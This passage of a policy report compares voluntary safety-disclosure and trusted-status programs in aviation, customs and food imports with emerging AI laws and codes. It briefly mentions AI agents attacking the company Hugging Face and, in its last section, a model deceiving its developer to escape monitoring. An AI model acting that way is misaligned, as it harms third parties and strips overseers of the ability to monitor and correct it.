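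The FAA was also relying on Southwest's disclosures without doing enough inspections of its own. It had not reviewed the airline's system for complying with safety orders since 1999, and it had not done 21 key inspections for at least five years. One of the two inspectors had raised concerns about the airline's compliance as early as 2003. When he pressed them, someone filed an anonymous complaint against him, which was never substantiated, and the FAA took him off oversight duties for five months. The FAA merely transferred the supervisor to another office.

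An internal FAA review had established the supervisor's role by April 2007, but the agency didn't start enforcement against Southwest until November. It proposed a fine of more than $10 million in 2008, and Southwest agreed in 2009 to pay $7.5 million.

### What the FAA changed

The inspector general made eight recommendations, and the FAA agreed to carry out six. From May 2008, the agency required a manager at the local FAA office to approve each disclosure and to confirm that the company had completed the fix. A senior airline official also had to sign. The FAA began writing a rule under which inspectors who joined an airline they had overseen could not represent it before the agency for two years.

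The FAA refused to rotate supervisory inspectors between offices. It estimated that moving a third of its principal inspectors each year would cost $12 million a year, and it didn't want to uproot inspectors' families. The agency only partly agreed to create an independent body to investigate employees' safety concerns, offering a new internal reporting process instead. The auditors called this response unacceptable.

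A separate team of outside experts made 13 recommendations on subjects including voluntary disclosure and the FAA's culture (AeroSafety World, 2008). In 2012 Congress required the FAA to check that neither an inspector nor the company had previously reported a violation with the same root cause. This gives inspectors a clearer basis for rejecting repeat disclosures, though the current rules still let them decide case by case. They also have to judge whether two violations share a root cause, because breaches of the same rule may have different causes.

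The FAA still had trouble overseeing Southwest. Creedy describes a 2020 audit that found ineffective oversight had let the airline fly aircraft in an "unknown airworthiness state". AVweb's *FAA Admits Lax Oversight Of Southwest Airlines* reports that the Department of Transportation later substantiated several whistleblowers' complaints. Inspectors had found dealing with Southwest intimidating, and the airline had not properly certified 88 Boeing 737s bought overseas. These failures of ordinary oversight don't show that the new disclosure rules failed, but they suggest that a second signature does little to make a regulator more independent of a large company.

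### Gathering information rather than sorting airlines

The three systems mainly gather information and do little to separate careful airlines from careless ones. NASA removes names from the reports it receives. Most large US airlines have an ASAP program, so having one doesn't distinguish an airline from its competitors. The disclosure program for companies has no entrance test, gives participants no label to advertise, and doesn't let the public see what they reported.

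The disclosure systems would probably work less well if they separated careful airlines from careless ones. Careless airlines have the most mistakes to report, so the FAA wants reporting to be easy for them too. In the terms of the earlier models, the FAA is aiming for pooling, in which both types of airline take part.

The number of reports is also a poor guide to safety. Suppose one airline has 1,000 hazardous incidents a year and its employees report 30 percent of them, while another has 400 and its employees report 75 percent. Both airlines receive 300 reports, although the first has two and a half times as many incidents.

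The FAA can still learn from an airline's actions after it reports a problem. A single disclosure shows only that the airline found a problem and was willing to admit it. When Southwest kept disclosing violations of similar orders, the FAA should have inferred that the airline's fixes weren't working, but it could have concluded this only by following up on the earlier disclosures.

Whether these systems prevent accidents is also hard to test. Few large airlines are left outside them to serve as a comparison group, and fatal accidents are so rare that researchers could detect only an enormous effect. They could count near misses instead, but if the count came from voluntary reports, a program that encouraged reporting would seem to make flying more dangerous. They would need data that doesn't depend on someone choosing to report, such as radar tracks. After a collision near Washington in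 January 2025, investigators compared the two kinds of data for one airport.

### Close calls near Washington

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter collided with a PSA Airlines jet that was about to land at Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents, found that pilots and controllers had reported close calls between helicopters and airplanes there for years. Automated systems had recorded many more. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, gave Congress these figures as the agency's chair:

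| Source | What it recorded near the airport | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' ASAP reports, 2020–2024 | Close calls between helicopters and airplanes | About 1.5 |
| FAA radar data, 2018–2025 | Helicopters on two routes within 500 feet of an airplane | 5.6 |
| Collision-avoidance equipment, 2023–2025 | Instructions to pilots to take evasive action | About 15 |
| FAA risk-detection system, 2021–2024 | Helicopters and airplanes within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically | 390 |

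Pilots filed about one ASAP report for every 260 close approaches that the risk-detection system recorded. Most probably didn't seem worth reporting, because the rules let pilots pass close to aircraft they could see and had agreed to avoid. But even if every ASAP report had been about an encounter within 500 feet, pilots would have reported only about a quarter of those encounters. So voluntary reports are a poor way to measure how common a hazard is. These reports were still enough to show where the danger was, since some described airplanes approaching runway 33, where the PSA jet was about to land.

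The FAA had access to most of this information but did not recognize the risk. Its risk-detection system produced 874 preliminary reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025, and reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. The reviewers mainly checked whether anyone had broken a rule and did not normally look for voluntary reports of the same events. The FAA had not used its radar data to count close encounters.

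Other organizations had even less information. PSA had a safety management system and took part in a national program for sharing safety data, but it couldn't see the FAA's radar data or the output of the agency's risk-detection system. The Army didn't take part in that program, and pilots in the helicopter's brigade filed no hazard reports in the year before the accident. Helicopter operators mostly didn't know that their aircraft were setting off collision warnings in airliners. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures, so sharing this information might have prevented some close calls.

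Controllers in the airport's tower had also warned the FAA directly. After a near miss in the same area in 2013, a working group of controllers proposed moving or eliminating the section of the helicopter route beside the airport. A helicopter flying along the eastern shore of the Potomac River at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would pass only about 75 feet below an airplane landing on runway 33. FAA managers didn't adopt the proposal, and members of the group recalled getting little explanation. The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The agency refused, saying it used that term for hazards on the ground.

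The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* gives the probable cause as the FAA's placement of the helicopter route close to a runway approach and its failure to regularly review routes and data or act on recommendations. It also cites an overreliance on pilots to see and avoid one another. Other causes included the helicopter crew's failure to stay clear of the jet, the controllers' workload, and the Army's failure to make pilots aware of altimeter errors. The NTSB listed poor data sharing among the FAA, aircraft operators and others as a contributing factor. "For years, no one listened," Homendy said at the board's January 2026 meeting, as Skores and Muntean reported for CNN.

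The controllers had already identified both the location of this hazard and a remedy, so the FAA didn't have to find it unaided. Still, the agency receives reports about airports all over the country, and a hazard is easier to recognize after an accident. The FAA's two roles, regulating airlines and approving routes, may have made things worse. When an airline reports a violation, the FAA can require the airline to fix it, but near Washington the FAA would have had to change a helicopter route it had approved itself.

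Choosing careful airlines would not have prevented this collision either, because PSA took part in the voluntary programs and the main hazard was a route it didn't control. Many people had filed reports because reporting was confidential and protected them from punishment, but nobody who could move the route had to act on those reports.

### Changes since the collision

The FAA removed the helicopter route beside Reagan National Airport from its charts in March 2025. In December 2025, it announced that it would replace its separate safety management systems with a single agency-wide system so that it could act on near misses more quickly. The NTSB has asked the FAA to define a close encounter objectively, publish a database of such encounters, and promptly notify everyone involved in one. It also asked the Department of Transportation's inspector general to audit how the FAA's air traffic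 facilities manage safety and share data. In November, *New Report Highlights Continued Aviation Safety Concerns at Reagan National* (Daleo, 2026) described a National Academies review that reported hazardous gaps persisting near the airport.

The FAA also increased the protection for voluntary reports in an order it published on October 28, 2026. The order covers information that companies and other groups share through the U.S. Aviation Safety Team, a partnership of government and industry that looks for hazards affecting more than one company. *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the FAA can generally withhold this information from public records requests indefinitely. The order doesn't replace NASA's system or the other existing programs.

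In its *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025), the FAA expressed concern that companies would be reluctant to share sensitive information that might become public, especially before anyone had confirmed that a hazard was real. It can still release summaries that don't identify the source.

The final order doesn't protect information involving possible crimes, falsification, reckless conduct or substance abuse. The proposal also excluded reports that "generally demonstrate a lack of care, judgment, or responsibility". An exclusion this broad could discourage the reports the FAA most needs, because many serious hazards involve a lack of care.

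More protection for people who file voluntary reports may bring in more reports, but too few reports wasn't the main problem near Washington. The NTSB's proposed database might do more to make the FAA act, because outsiders could see where close encounters were increasing. The two approaches are compatible, since radar and other automatic systems can supply the database without exposing anyone who made a voluntary report.

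The proposal also covers information about which companies have adopted the safety team's recommendations and how well the measures worked. This information is much better evidence of care than whether a company filed a report. The FAA could use it to decide which companies to inspect more closely, but passengers and insurers could not use it to choose between airlines.

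## Trusted trader programs in customs

Customs agencies can open only a few of the containers that arrive, so they want to tell careful companies from careless ones. In November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks, the US customs agency, now called Customs and Border Protection (CBP), started the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (C-TPAT). Companies that tighten the security of their supply chains, and let CBP check that they have done so, can expect fewer examinations of their cargo. The program had almost 11,000 members in August 2025, including importers, trucking companies, customs brokers and foreign manufacturers, according to GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2026). Members accounted for more than half of US imports by value in fiscal year 2023.

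### From application to trusted status

An applicant submits a security profile describing how it protects its cargo. The profile must meet CBP's minimum criteria for the applicant's trade, such as written procedures for sealing containers, screening of new employees, and barriers around storage yards. CBP compares the profile with the criteria and checks the company's history of customs violations. If CBP finds no problem, it certifies the company. CBP staff later validate the profile by meeting the company's managers and visiting some of its sites to check that the security measures exist.

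CBP's computers give every arriving shipment a risk score, which helps officers decide what to examine. Membership lowers the score. A 2006 law created three tiers of benefits, which GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2008) describes:

| Tier | What CBP has done | Benefits may include |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reviewed the company's paperwork and record | A small cut in the risk score |
| 2 | Validated its security, if possible within a year | A larger cut, fewer examinations and priority when CBP searches cargo |
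| 3 | Found that its security exceeds the minimum | Further cuts and faster release, even when the terrorism threat is high |

For a newly certified (Tier 1) importer, CBP can lower a shipment's risk score by at most 20 percent of the score that marks a shipment as high-risk. Officers can still examine any shipment. CBP must revalidate members at least every four years, and it can suspend or remove those that don't meet the program's requirements.

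### Trust before verification

At first CBP gave companies benefits as soon as it received their applications, without reading their security profiles. It stopped doing this in February 2004, but it still granted benefits before anyone had visited the company. GAO's *Cargo Security* (2005) found that by November 2004 CBP had certified about 4,200 companies and validated 409.

The validations weren't rigorous either. CBP and the company agreed on what to check and where, and CBP had no minimum standard for a validation. It discouraged its staff from using a checklist because it didn't want to seem to be auditing companies. For one major retailer that imported mostly from Asia, the validation team visited facilities in Central America.

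CBP objected that GAO put too much weight on validation. It said that C-TPAT was a partnership and that the US government could hardly regulate security at foreign factories, whereas a large importer could demand improvements from its suppliers. That is a good argument for having the program, but a weaker one for examining a company's cargo less before checking whether the company has made such demands.

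By the end of 2007 CBP had hired many more specialists and validated 79 percent of certified members. It had also given the specialists an electronic questionnaire of about 250 to more than 900 lines to make their visits more consistent. But every answer defaulted to "no", so a reader couldn't tell a missing security measure from a skipped question. The specialists didn't test whether security measures worked, which CBP considered impractical, and the 11 specialists GAO interviewed weren't using companies' own audits instead. CBP also didn't require specialists who found problems to confirm that companies had fixed them. In two of three sample letters, CBP told companies that they qualified for Tier 2 or Tier 3 but listed security improvements they still had to make.

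U.S. Customs and Border Protection reported that 98 percent of the members of its trusted trader program complied with its security guidelines in fiscal year 2007. Its checks would probably have produced a high figure whether or not the members were careful.

Staffing is still tight. In 2007 CBP expected each specialist to complete 20 validations a year. At that rate, revalidating 11,000 members every four years would take about 137 people, and in July 2025 the whole program had 157.

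### How inspection relief can pay for security

Relief from inspection tends to attract firms with something to hide, but it can also give honest firms a reason to spend more on security. *Securing the Containerized Supply Chain* (Bakshi and Gans, 2010) models C-TPAT as a game. CBP first decides how often to inspect cargo and audit members, then companies decide whether to join, and finally terrorists choose the container most likely to get through.

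In the model, a company joins if

*c* ≤ (*n* − *m*) × *d*,

where *c* is the cost per container of meeting the program's requirements, including audits, *n* and *m* are the shares of nonmembers' and members' containers that CBP inspects, and *d* is what an inspection costs the company in delay. Companies with low compliance costs join and the rest stay out, which is the separation that a regulator wants.

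Figures from the period give a rough idea of what joining was worth. The average container arriving in 2004 held about $27,000 of goods, and Bakshi and Gans cite an estimate that a day's delay costs about 0.5 percent of the goods' value, or $134. CBP inspected 5 or 6 percent of nonmembers' containers and said it examined members' cargo 3.5 times less often. If an inspection took three days, membership would have saved about $17 per container. Importers in a University of Virginia survey spent an average of about $31,000 more on security in 2005 than in the year before they joined. An importer would therefore have needed about 1,800 containers a year to break even on inspections alone. As in Project XL, a company's size could easily matter more than how careful it was, though some small companies join because their customers insist on it.

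Members would also be tempted to take the relief and skip the security measures. In the model, an audit always catches cheats, who lose the benefit of membership for the year and pay a penalty. If the penalty is *k* times that benefit, CBP has to audit a share 1/(1 + *k*) of members each year to keep them all honest. With a penalty equal to the benefit, it must audit half of them. The law's four-year limit requires CBP to audit roughly a quarter of members each year, which is enough only if the penalty is at least three times the benefit.

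CBP mainly punishes members by suspending or removing them. If a member caught cheating loses only one year's benefit, auditing a quarter of members deters only those whose compliance costs are less than a quarter of that benefit. The threat is stronger for a company that expects to stay out for several years, but real validations miss problems that the model's audits would catch.

Bakshi and Gans also find that CBP may gain by inspecting some containers more often than security requires, because the extra delay pushes companies to join. At least in the cases they could solve, membership falls when CBP gets more inspectors or better scanners, because CBP can then check more cargo itself and has less need for companies to do the work. A shrinking program could therefore mean that border security is improving.

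### Where a smuggler would hide

The model assumes that members' cargo is safer. If it isn't, the program makes members' shipments a better place to hide contraband. Suppose that company security stops 10 percent of smuggling attempts at ordinary companies and 30 percent at members with sound security, and that when CBP inspects a shipment, it catches 90 percent of the attempts that company security missed. CBP inspects 6 percent of ordinary shipments and 50 percent of suspicious-looking ones, and divides both rates by 3.5 for members.

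| Shipper | Chance that contraband gets through, ordinary shipment | Chance that contraband gets through, suspicious-looking shipment |
|---|---|---|
| Nonmember | 85% | 50% |
| Member with sound security | 69% | 61% |
| Member that fakes its security | 89% | 78% |

Fake membership helps a smuggler only a little with an ordinary shipment, because U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) inspects so few containers anyway. It helps far more with a shipment that would otherwise have attracted attention. For such a shipment, a smuggler does better using even a member with good security than a nonmember, because CBP loses more protection by inspecting members less than it gains from the member's security. An agency can avoid this by reducing inspections less for members' shipments that look suspicious for other reasons.

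Smugglers use members' supply chains. CBP linked 480 members to about 2,200 security incidents in fiscal years 2020 through 2024, and about half of the incidents involved drugs. In September 2021, officers seized prescription medication from a shipment involving an air carrier that belonged to C-TPAT. Staff recorded that they would not analyze the incident and gave no reason. The carrier was involved in 37 more incidents before CBP suspended it in October 2023. CBP reinstated it in April 2024. The carrier had another incident that same day and 76 more by the end of September 2024, and GAO found no sign that CBP had acted against it again.

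A member with dozens of incidents should have lost its reduced scrutiny until CBP understood why they kept happening. The incidents don't prove that smugglers chose the carrier for its status or that the carrier was careless, because an airline carries cargo for many shippers and CBP began recording more kinds of incident around that time.

CBP's guidance required staff to analyze every incident involving a member, and they completed 35 analyses. GAO counted 166 members that CBP had suspended or removed, about a third of those with incidents, though some of the records appeared to be duplicates. CBP officials said they try to fix problems with a member before punishing it, and decide case by case. They had not estimated how many staff such cases would need, partly because they didn't expect members to be involved in incidents.

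Congress ordered this review in a 2024 law that also provided for a trial to open C-TPAT to more logistics companies. The review found that CBP had not published a strategic plan for the program since 2004 and had no system for reviewing its security criteria every year, although federal law requires both. CBP last updated the criteria in 2020. It agreed to all six recommendations, including one to set clear rules for when to suspend a member.

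### Do members' goods move faster?

Speed and cost should be easy to measure, since CBP records every examination. In the University of Virginia survey, 35 percent of the importers who answered the question said CBP inspected them less often after they joined, 44 percent saw no change and 7 percent said inspections had increased. CBP found this encouraging because it had been inspecting more cargo overall since 2001. But only 29 percent of members responded to the survey, and companies that liked the program may have been more likely to respond.

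CBP later made much bolder claims, telling companies that Tier 3 members' shipments were nine times less likely to undergo a security examination than nonmembers' shipments. GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2017) examined CBP's data for fiscal years 2011 through 2015 and found that members did not consistently face fewer examinations or shorter processing times than nonmembers, and that Tier 2 members did not consistently do better than Tier 1 members. The results surprised C-TPAT's managers, who then found errors in the data. Members may have been getting the benefits, but for years CBP could not reliably tell whether they were.

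Even accurate figures would partly reflect selection, because CBP checks importers' records before admitting them. Studies of whether trusted status increases a company's exports have the same problem, since a company that takes the trouble to qualify may already be planning to export more.

### Why nobody can measure the security

C-TPAT's main purpose is to stop terrorists from smuggling a weapon of mass destruction in cargo. As of 2008 there was no known case of anyone moving such a weapon in a shipping container. As with refinery explosions, years without a disaster are weak evidence of safety. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack is 0.5 percent if the program works and 1 percent if it doesn't. Someone who was 50 percent sure at the start that the program works should be only 53 percent sure after 25 years without an attack.

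Members were involved in about 1 percent of the roughly 215,000 drug seizures and other incidents that CBP recorded in the cargo supply chain from fiscal year 2020 through 2024, although they handle about half of imports by value. Part of this gap may arise because CBP finds less contraband in cargo that it examines less often. If members and nonmembers smuggled equally often and CBP examined nonmembers 3.5 times as often, it could find 3.5 times as much contraband among nonmembers.

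The two counts also cover different things. Express delivery companies, much of whose cargo is small parcels, accounted for 81 percent of all incidents, while C-TPAT's members mostly move larger cargo. Counterfeit goods made up 39 percent of all incidents, but the log of members' incidents included almost none until 2024, when C-TPAT began recording small trademark violations. Members accounted for about 2 percent of incidents that year. The log also leaves out incidents that members reported themselves or that field offices found.

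CBP could compare members with nonmembers much more fairly by using its random inspections, which apply to both. If officers chose shipments at random and searched them equally thoroughly, the results would show whether members' shipments contained contraband less often. They wouldn't show whether C-TPAT had caused the difference, or whether a lock that stops a drug smuggler would also stop a terrorist.

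### Trusted traders in other countries

Many other countries have similar programs. In 2005 the World Customs Organization, an association of national customs agencies, adopted a framework of security standards under which a customs agency can approve a company as an Authorized Economic Operator. GAO reported in 2008 that CBP had taken a leading role in developing such standards. *Securing containerized supply chain through public and private partnership* (Nikoofal, Pourakbar and Gumus, 2023) reports that government programs to secure supply chains now have tens of thousands of members worldwide.

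The European Union has run its Authorized Economic Operator program since 2008. While C-TPAT concentrates on security, the EU program offers one authorization for simpler customs procedures and another for security, and a company can hold both. Applicants need a good record of obeying customs and tax rules, well-kept accounts and sound finances. Those seeking the security authorization must also protect their premises and cargo.

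Under a mutual recognition arrangement, two customs agencies accept each other's validations. A company that one agency has approved can expect fewer inspections by the other. By July 2025 the United States had signed 19 of these arrangements, covering 45 countries. They spare companies a second round of visits and help CBP check foreign sites that its own staff can't easily reach. But each agency depends on the other's standards. A smuggler could seek approval from whichever agency checks least, and that agency's partners might not notice, because they see the approval but not the visit behind it. The arrangements aren't binding, so an agency that loses confidence in a partner can resume its own checks.

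In 2023 the European Commission proposed a more demanding status, called "Trust and Check", in its reform of EU customs. A trader would give customs authorities access to its electronic records of goods and their movements. In return, it could release some goods itself, without waiting for customs to act on each shipment. This should make compliance harder to fake, because keeping a large set of business records consistently false is harder than preparing for a visit every few years. But the requirement is easier to meet for a large company with modern software than for a careful small one, and false information entered at a foreign factory would still look consistent in the importer's system.

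### The FDA's program for food importers

C-TPAT attracted thousands of companies with quick benefits and light checks. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) demands more before granting benefits in its Voluntary Qualified Importer Program. Congress ordered the program in a 2011 food safety law, and it opened to applicants in 2018. A food importer needs a history of importing, a quality assurance program and a clean record, and must pay the FDA an annual fee. Its foreign suppliers must have certificates from accredited auditors. In return, the FDA releases the importer's shipments faster and generally examines them only if it has a particular reason, but few importers have joined.

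The reward is small because the FDA physically examines only a small share of food shipments. Suppose an importer brings in 1,000 shipments a year, the FDA examines 2 percent of them, and each examination costs the importer $500 in delay. Avoiding all 20 examinations saves $10,000. If the fee and the suppliers' audits cost $40,000, even a very careful importer would not join unless it had at least 4,000 shipments a year or customers who valued the status.

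The fee doesn't help the FDA tell careful importers from careless ones, because both pay the same amount. The suppliers' audits are more useful, since a well-run food factory should pass them more easily. The FDA could make the program more attractive by examining nonmembers' food more often, the kind of deliberate delay that Bakshi and Gans describe. But it would need more inspectors, and some of the food would spoil while it waited.

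## What laws and codes offer AI developers for proving their care

AI developers don't wait at a border as importers do, and few agencies inspect them routinely, so lawmakers have mostly offered them protection from lawsuits or penalties instead of faster clearance or fewer inspections. The offers differ in what a developer has to show and in whether anyone checks it before the developer benefits.

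| Law or code | What the developer must show | Who checks | What the developer gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813, first version (2025) | Heightened care and compliance with best practices | A private certifier that the state has designated | A defense against injury and property claims |
| SB 813 as signed (2026) | An audit of controls that state law requires | An independent auditor | A court can take the audit into account |
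| EU code of practice | It keeps the code's commitments | The European Commission's AI Office | A recognized way to show compliance with EU law |
| Texas's AI law | It found its violation through testing, feedback or review | Nobody, until the attorney general acts | No liability for that violation |
| RISE Act (federal bill) | It published its model's documentation and known flaws | Nobody, until someone sues | Immunity from some claims |
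| Illinois SB 3444 (state bill) | It published safety reports and wasn't reckless | Nobody, until someone sues | Limited liability for catastrophic harm |

### How California's reward shrank

SB 813 began as the most generous of these offers. The March 2025 version would have had California's attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have been a complete defense, except against claims of intentional misconduct.

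The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of that version, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), gives the example of a company that buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could hold neither the company nor the developer liable. The committee also expected certifiers that compete for customers to lower their standards. The bill's sponsor, a nonprofit called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier.

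The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption. A court would have assumed that the developer of a certified product had taken due care, unless it saw admissible evidence to the contrary. This was a much smaller reward, because someone who sues for negligence normally has to prove carelessness anyway. The presumption would have helped a developer mainly when the other side had almost no evidence.

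Legislators later removed the presumption too, as the successive versions in CalMatters Digital Democracy's *SB 813* show. By mid-2026 the bill instead proposed a state commission that would write two sets of standards, one for complying with the law and an "advanced" one for systems that went substantially beyond it. A careful developer could have distinguished itself by meeting the advanced standard, but amendments on August 24 removed the commission and its standards.

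The Assembly passed what was left of SB 813 by 67 votes to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*, and the Senate agreed by 37 to 0. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 9, 2026. The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* reproduces, gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. No developer has to hire one. A verifier can charge the developer it assesses, but only at market rates, and the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must also decide when to suspend verifiers, for example over conflicts of interest or misleading audit reports.

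No immunity or presumption remains. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed one of the standards identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This probably adds little, because courts could already consider whether a company followed industry standards, as the Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out in 2025. The clause also applies whatever the audit's result, so an injured person might be able to use an audit that found problems.

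California will therefore vouch for verifiers but not for developers, and the agency must publish a statement that it isn't endorsing any AI system. A developer that hires a designated verifier gets a more credible report, but the report's value will depend on how customers, insurers and courts treat it.

### Who supported and opposed the bill

In 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet opposed the bill because they thought its terms were vague and it gave industry too small a role. Trial lawyers and consumer groups objected to the legal protection, which one coalition argued would let developers "recklessly cut corners".

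In July 2026, when the bill no longer included the legal protection, those lawyers and consumer groups were no longer registered opponents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists supporters including the Omidyar Network, Oakland Privacy, Children Now and the Little Hoover Commission, a state oversight body. TechNet still opposed the bill, partly because developers could face different verification standards in each state. The Chamber of Commerce wanted it amended and doubted that a seven-member commission could know enough about every use of AI.

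The Business Software Alliance (2026) welcomed the August amendments but still opposed the bill. It argued that companies might feel they had to get a voluntary audit to protect themselves in court, and it wanted the bill to state that nobody could use the absence of an audit to prove negligence. The final law provides only that failing to meet a standard doesn't establish liability by itself, so a lawyer could still ask why a developer never had an audit.

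OpenAI belongs to the Business Software Alliance but endorsed the bill on the day Newsom signed it. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote on OpenAI's behalf that it had reconsidered some bills because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. The company would still prefer Congress to require independent assessments nationally.

### A registry for auditors

Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. It creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or conduct "covered" audits, which check the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. The public can report an auditor's misconduct, and the Government Operations Agency can remove auditors who break the rules and refer them to the attorney general, according to CalMatters Digital Democracy's *AB 1405*.

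Auditors may not audit a company if they have a financial or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They also may not seek or accept employment with a company while auditing it. An earlier version of the rule would have barred them from working for the company for 12 months after the audit. The weaker rule lets them join it right away, the kind of quick move that caused trouble between the FAA and Southwest Airlines.

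Auditors' costs can also make them dependent on developers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, as Stan (2026) reported in *California is deciding who may verify AI*. That doesn't mean METR's conclusions were biased, but few nonprofits could pay such a bill for every investigation, and a developer could refuse to help next time. Anthropic has suggested that governments fund evaluators directly or arrange a shared pool of money, so that no evaluator depends on one developer.

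### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe, such as those behind chatbots. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. The Act states these duties broadly. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code, drafted by independent experts, with more detailed ways to meet them.

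The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models and requires a developer to write a safety framework, evaluate its models, and send the Commission's AI Office a report on why it considers each model's risks acceptable. The developer usually also has to let outside evaluators examine the model.

A signatory can rely on the code to show that it is complying with the Act. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission said it would focus on whether signatories kept their commitments. It may also count those commitments in a company's favor when setting a fine, which can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that doesn't sign must show compliance another way, for example by comparing its own measures with the code's, and can expect more requests for information.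 This resembles tiered supervision, except that a developer gets lighter treatment for committing to the code rather than for a record of compliance.

Under the terms of the EU's AI code of practice, following the code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. OpenAI (2025) sought a stronger reward for signing in an August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom. It urged California to avoid duplicating rules like the EU's and, PYMNTS reported, proposed that the state presume the code's signatories comply with its AI rules. California's main AI safety law, SB 53, instead requires large developers to publish how they incorporate international standards.

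Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. Meta declined, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach, so it has to show in another way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Refusing to sign is weak evidence of carelessness, because a developer may test its models thoroughly and still object to the copyright terms or think its lawyers can defend a different approach.

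The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. During the preceding year, the AI Office had promised to treat signatories that hadn't yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. It can now demand documents, evaluate models itself and seek fines. Four months is too short to compare how signatories and other developers fare, so the 2025 guidelines are still the best indication of any difference in treatment. In June 2026 the EU also appointed 60 independent experts, who don't depend on developers' money and can alert the AI Office to systemic risks.

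### Protection that nobody checks in advance

Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, bans a short list of practices, such as developing AI with the intent to encourage suicide or to discriminate unlawfully. A company isn't liable for a violation that it discovers through outside feedback or its own testing, or by following a state agency's guidelines. It also isn't liable for a violation that it discovers through an internal review, if it substantially complies with a recognized framework for managing AI risks, such as the one from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology.

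The Texas defense resembles EPA's Audit Policy but doesn't require the company to report what it found, so Texas may learn nothing unless the attorney general is already investigating. The defense is also narrower than it seems, because most of the bans on private companies require intent, and testing will seldom reveal an intentional violation that the company didn't already know about. Even without the defense, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, and the penalty for one that can't be fixed is at most $200,000, so few large developers would change how they test their models to qualify for it.

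The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would offer developers much more. It covers AI products that professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers use to serve clients. The developer would have to describe the model's training, performance and limits publicly, publish the main instructions that shape its behavior, and tell professionals about its known failures. In return, the developer would be immune from most lawsuits over the model's errors. If an AI system misread a scan, for instance, the patient could still sue the doctor but generally not the developer.

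A developer would lose this immunity if it acted recklessly or committed fraud. It would also have to update its documentation within 30 days of discovering a significant new failure, so the bill does require hazard evidence. But no agency would check the documents beforehand, and a court would examine them only after someone was hurt and sued.

Illinois's SB 3444 concerns much larger accidents. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), the bill's "critical harms" include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, property damage of at least $1 billion, and the use of AI to develop weapons such as biological ones. A developer would have some protection from liability for these harms if it hadn't caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety and transparency reports. A merely negligent developer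 could thus be better protected after a catastrophe than after an ordinary accident. The bill would also weaken the threat of liability for catastrophes, where accident records are least informative.

Fathom has tried to spread the idea behind SB 813's first version. Its co-founder Andrew Freedman told Axios (*Bill spotlight*) that it was looking for legislators in several states to propose voluntary certification, for children's safety for example, in exchange for protection from certain legal risks. According to TechNet's letter opposing the California bill, by July 2026 Ohio had a bill on independent verification organizations, HB 628, and Connecticut's SB 5 included a pilot program. Freedman expected certifiers to emerge whatever legislators did, but thought they would work better if states set specific goals for them.

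The offers above protect developers from the state or from people they have harmed, but the term "safe harbor" is also used for protecting researchers from developers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to sue outside researchers, or suspend their accounts, for testing models in good faith. Such a promise lets others look for hazards the developer may have missed, but it gives the developer no legal protection for what they find.

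### What developers must report anyway

A developer can't earn much credit for volunteering what the law already requires. Under SB 53, developers of the most advanced models have had to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services since January 2026. They generally have 15 days to report, but must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers and lets the attorney general seek civil penalties for noncompliance (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025).

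Once New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, large developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice specifies deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment.

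These duties leave out much of the evidence a regulator would want. In California, the theft of a model or a developer's loss of control over one counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring also counts if the incident shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but not if it occurs in a test designed to elicit such behavior. Reporting near misses and alarming test results therefore remains mostly voluntary, although large developers must regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally.

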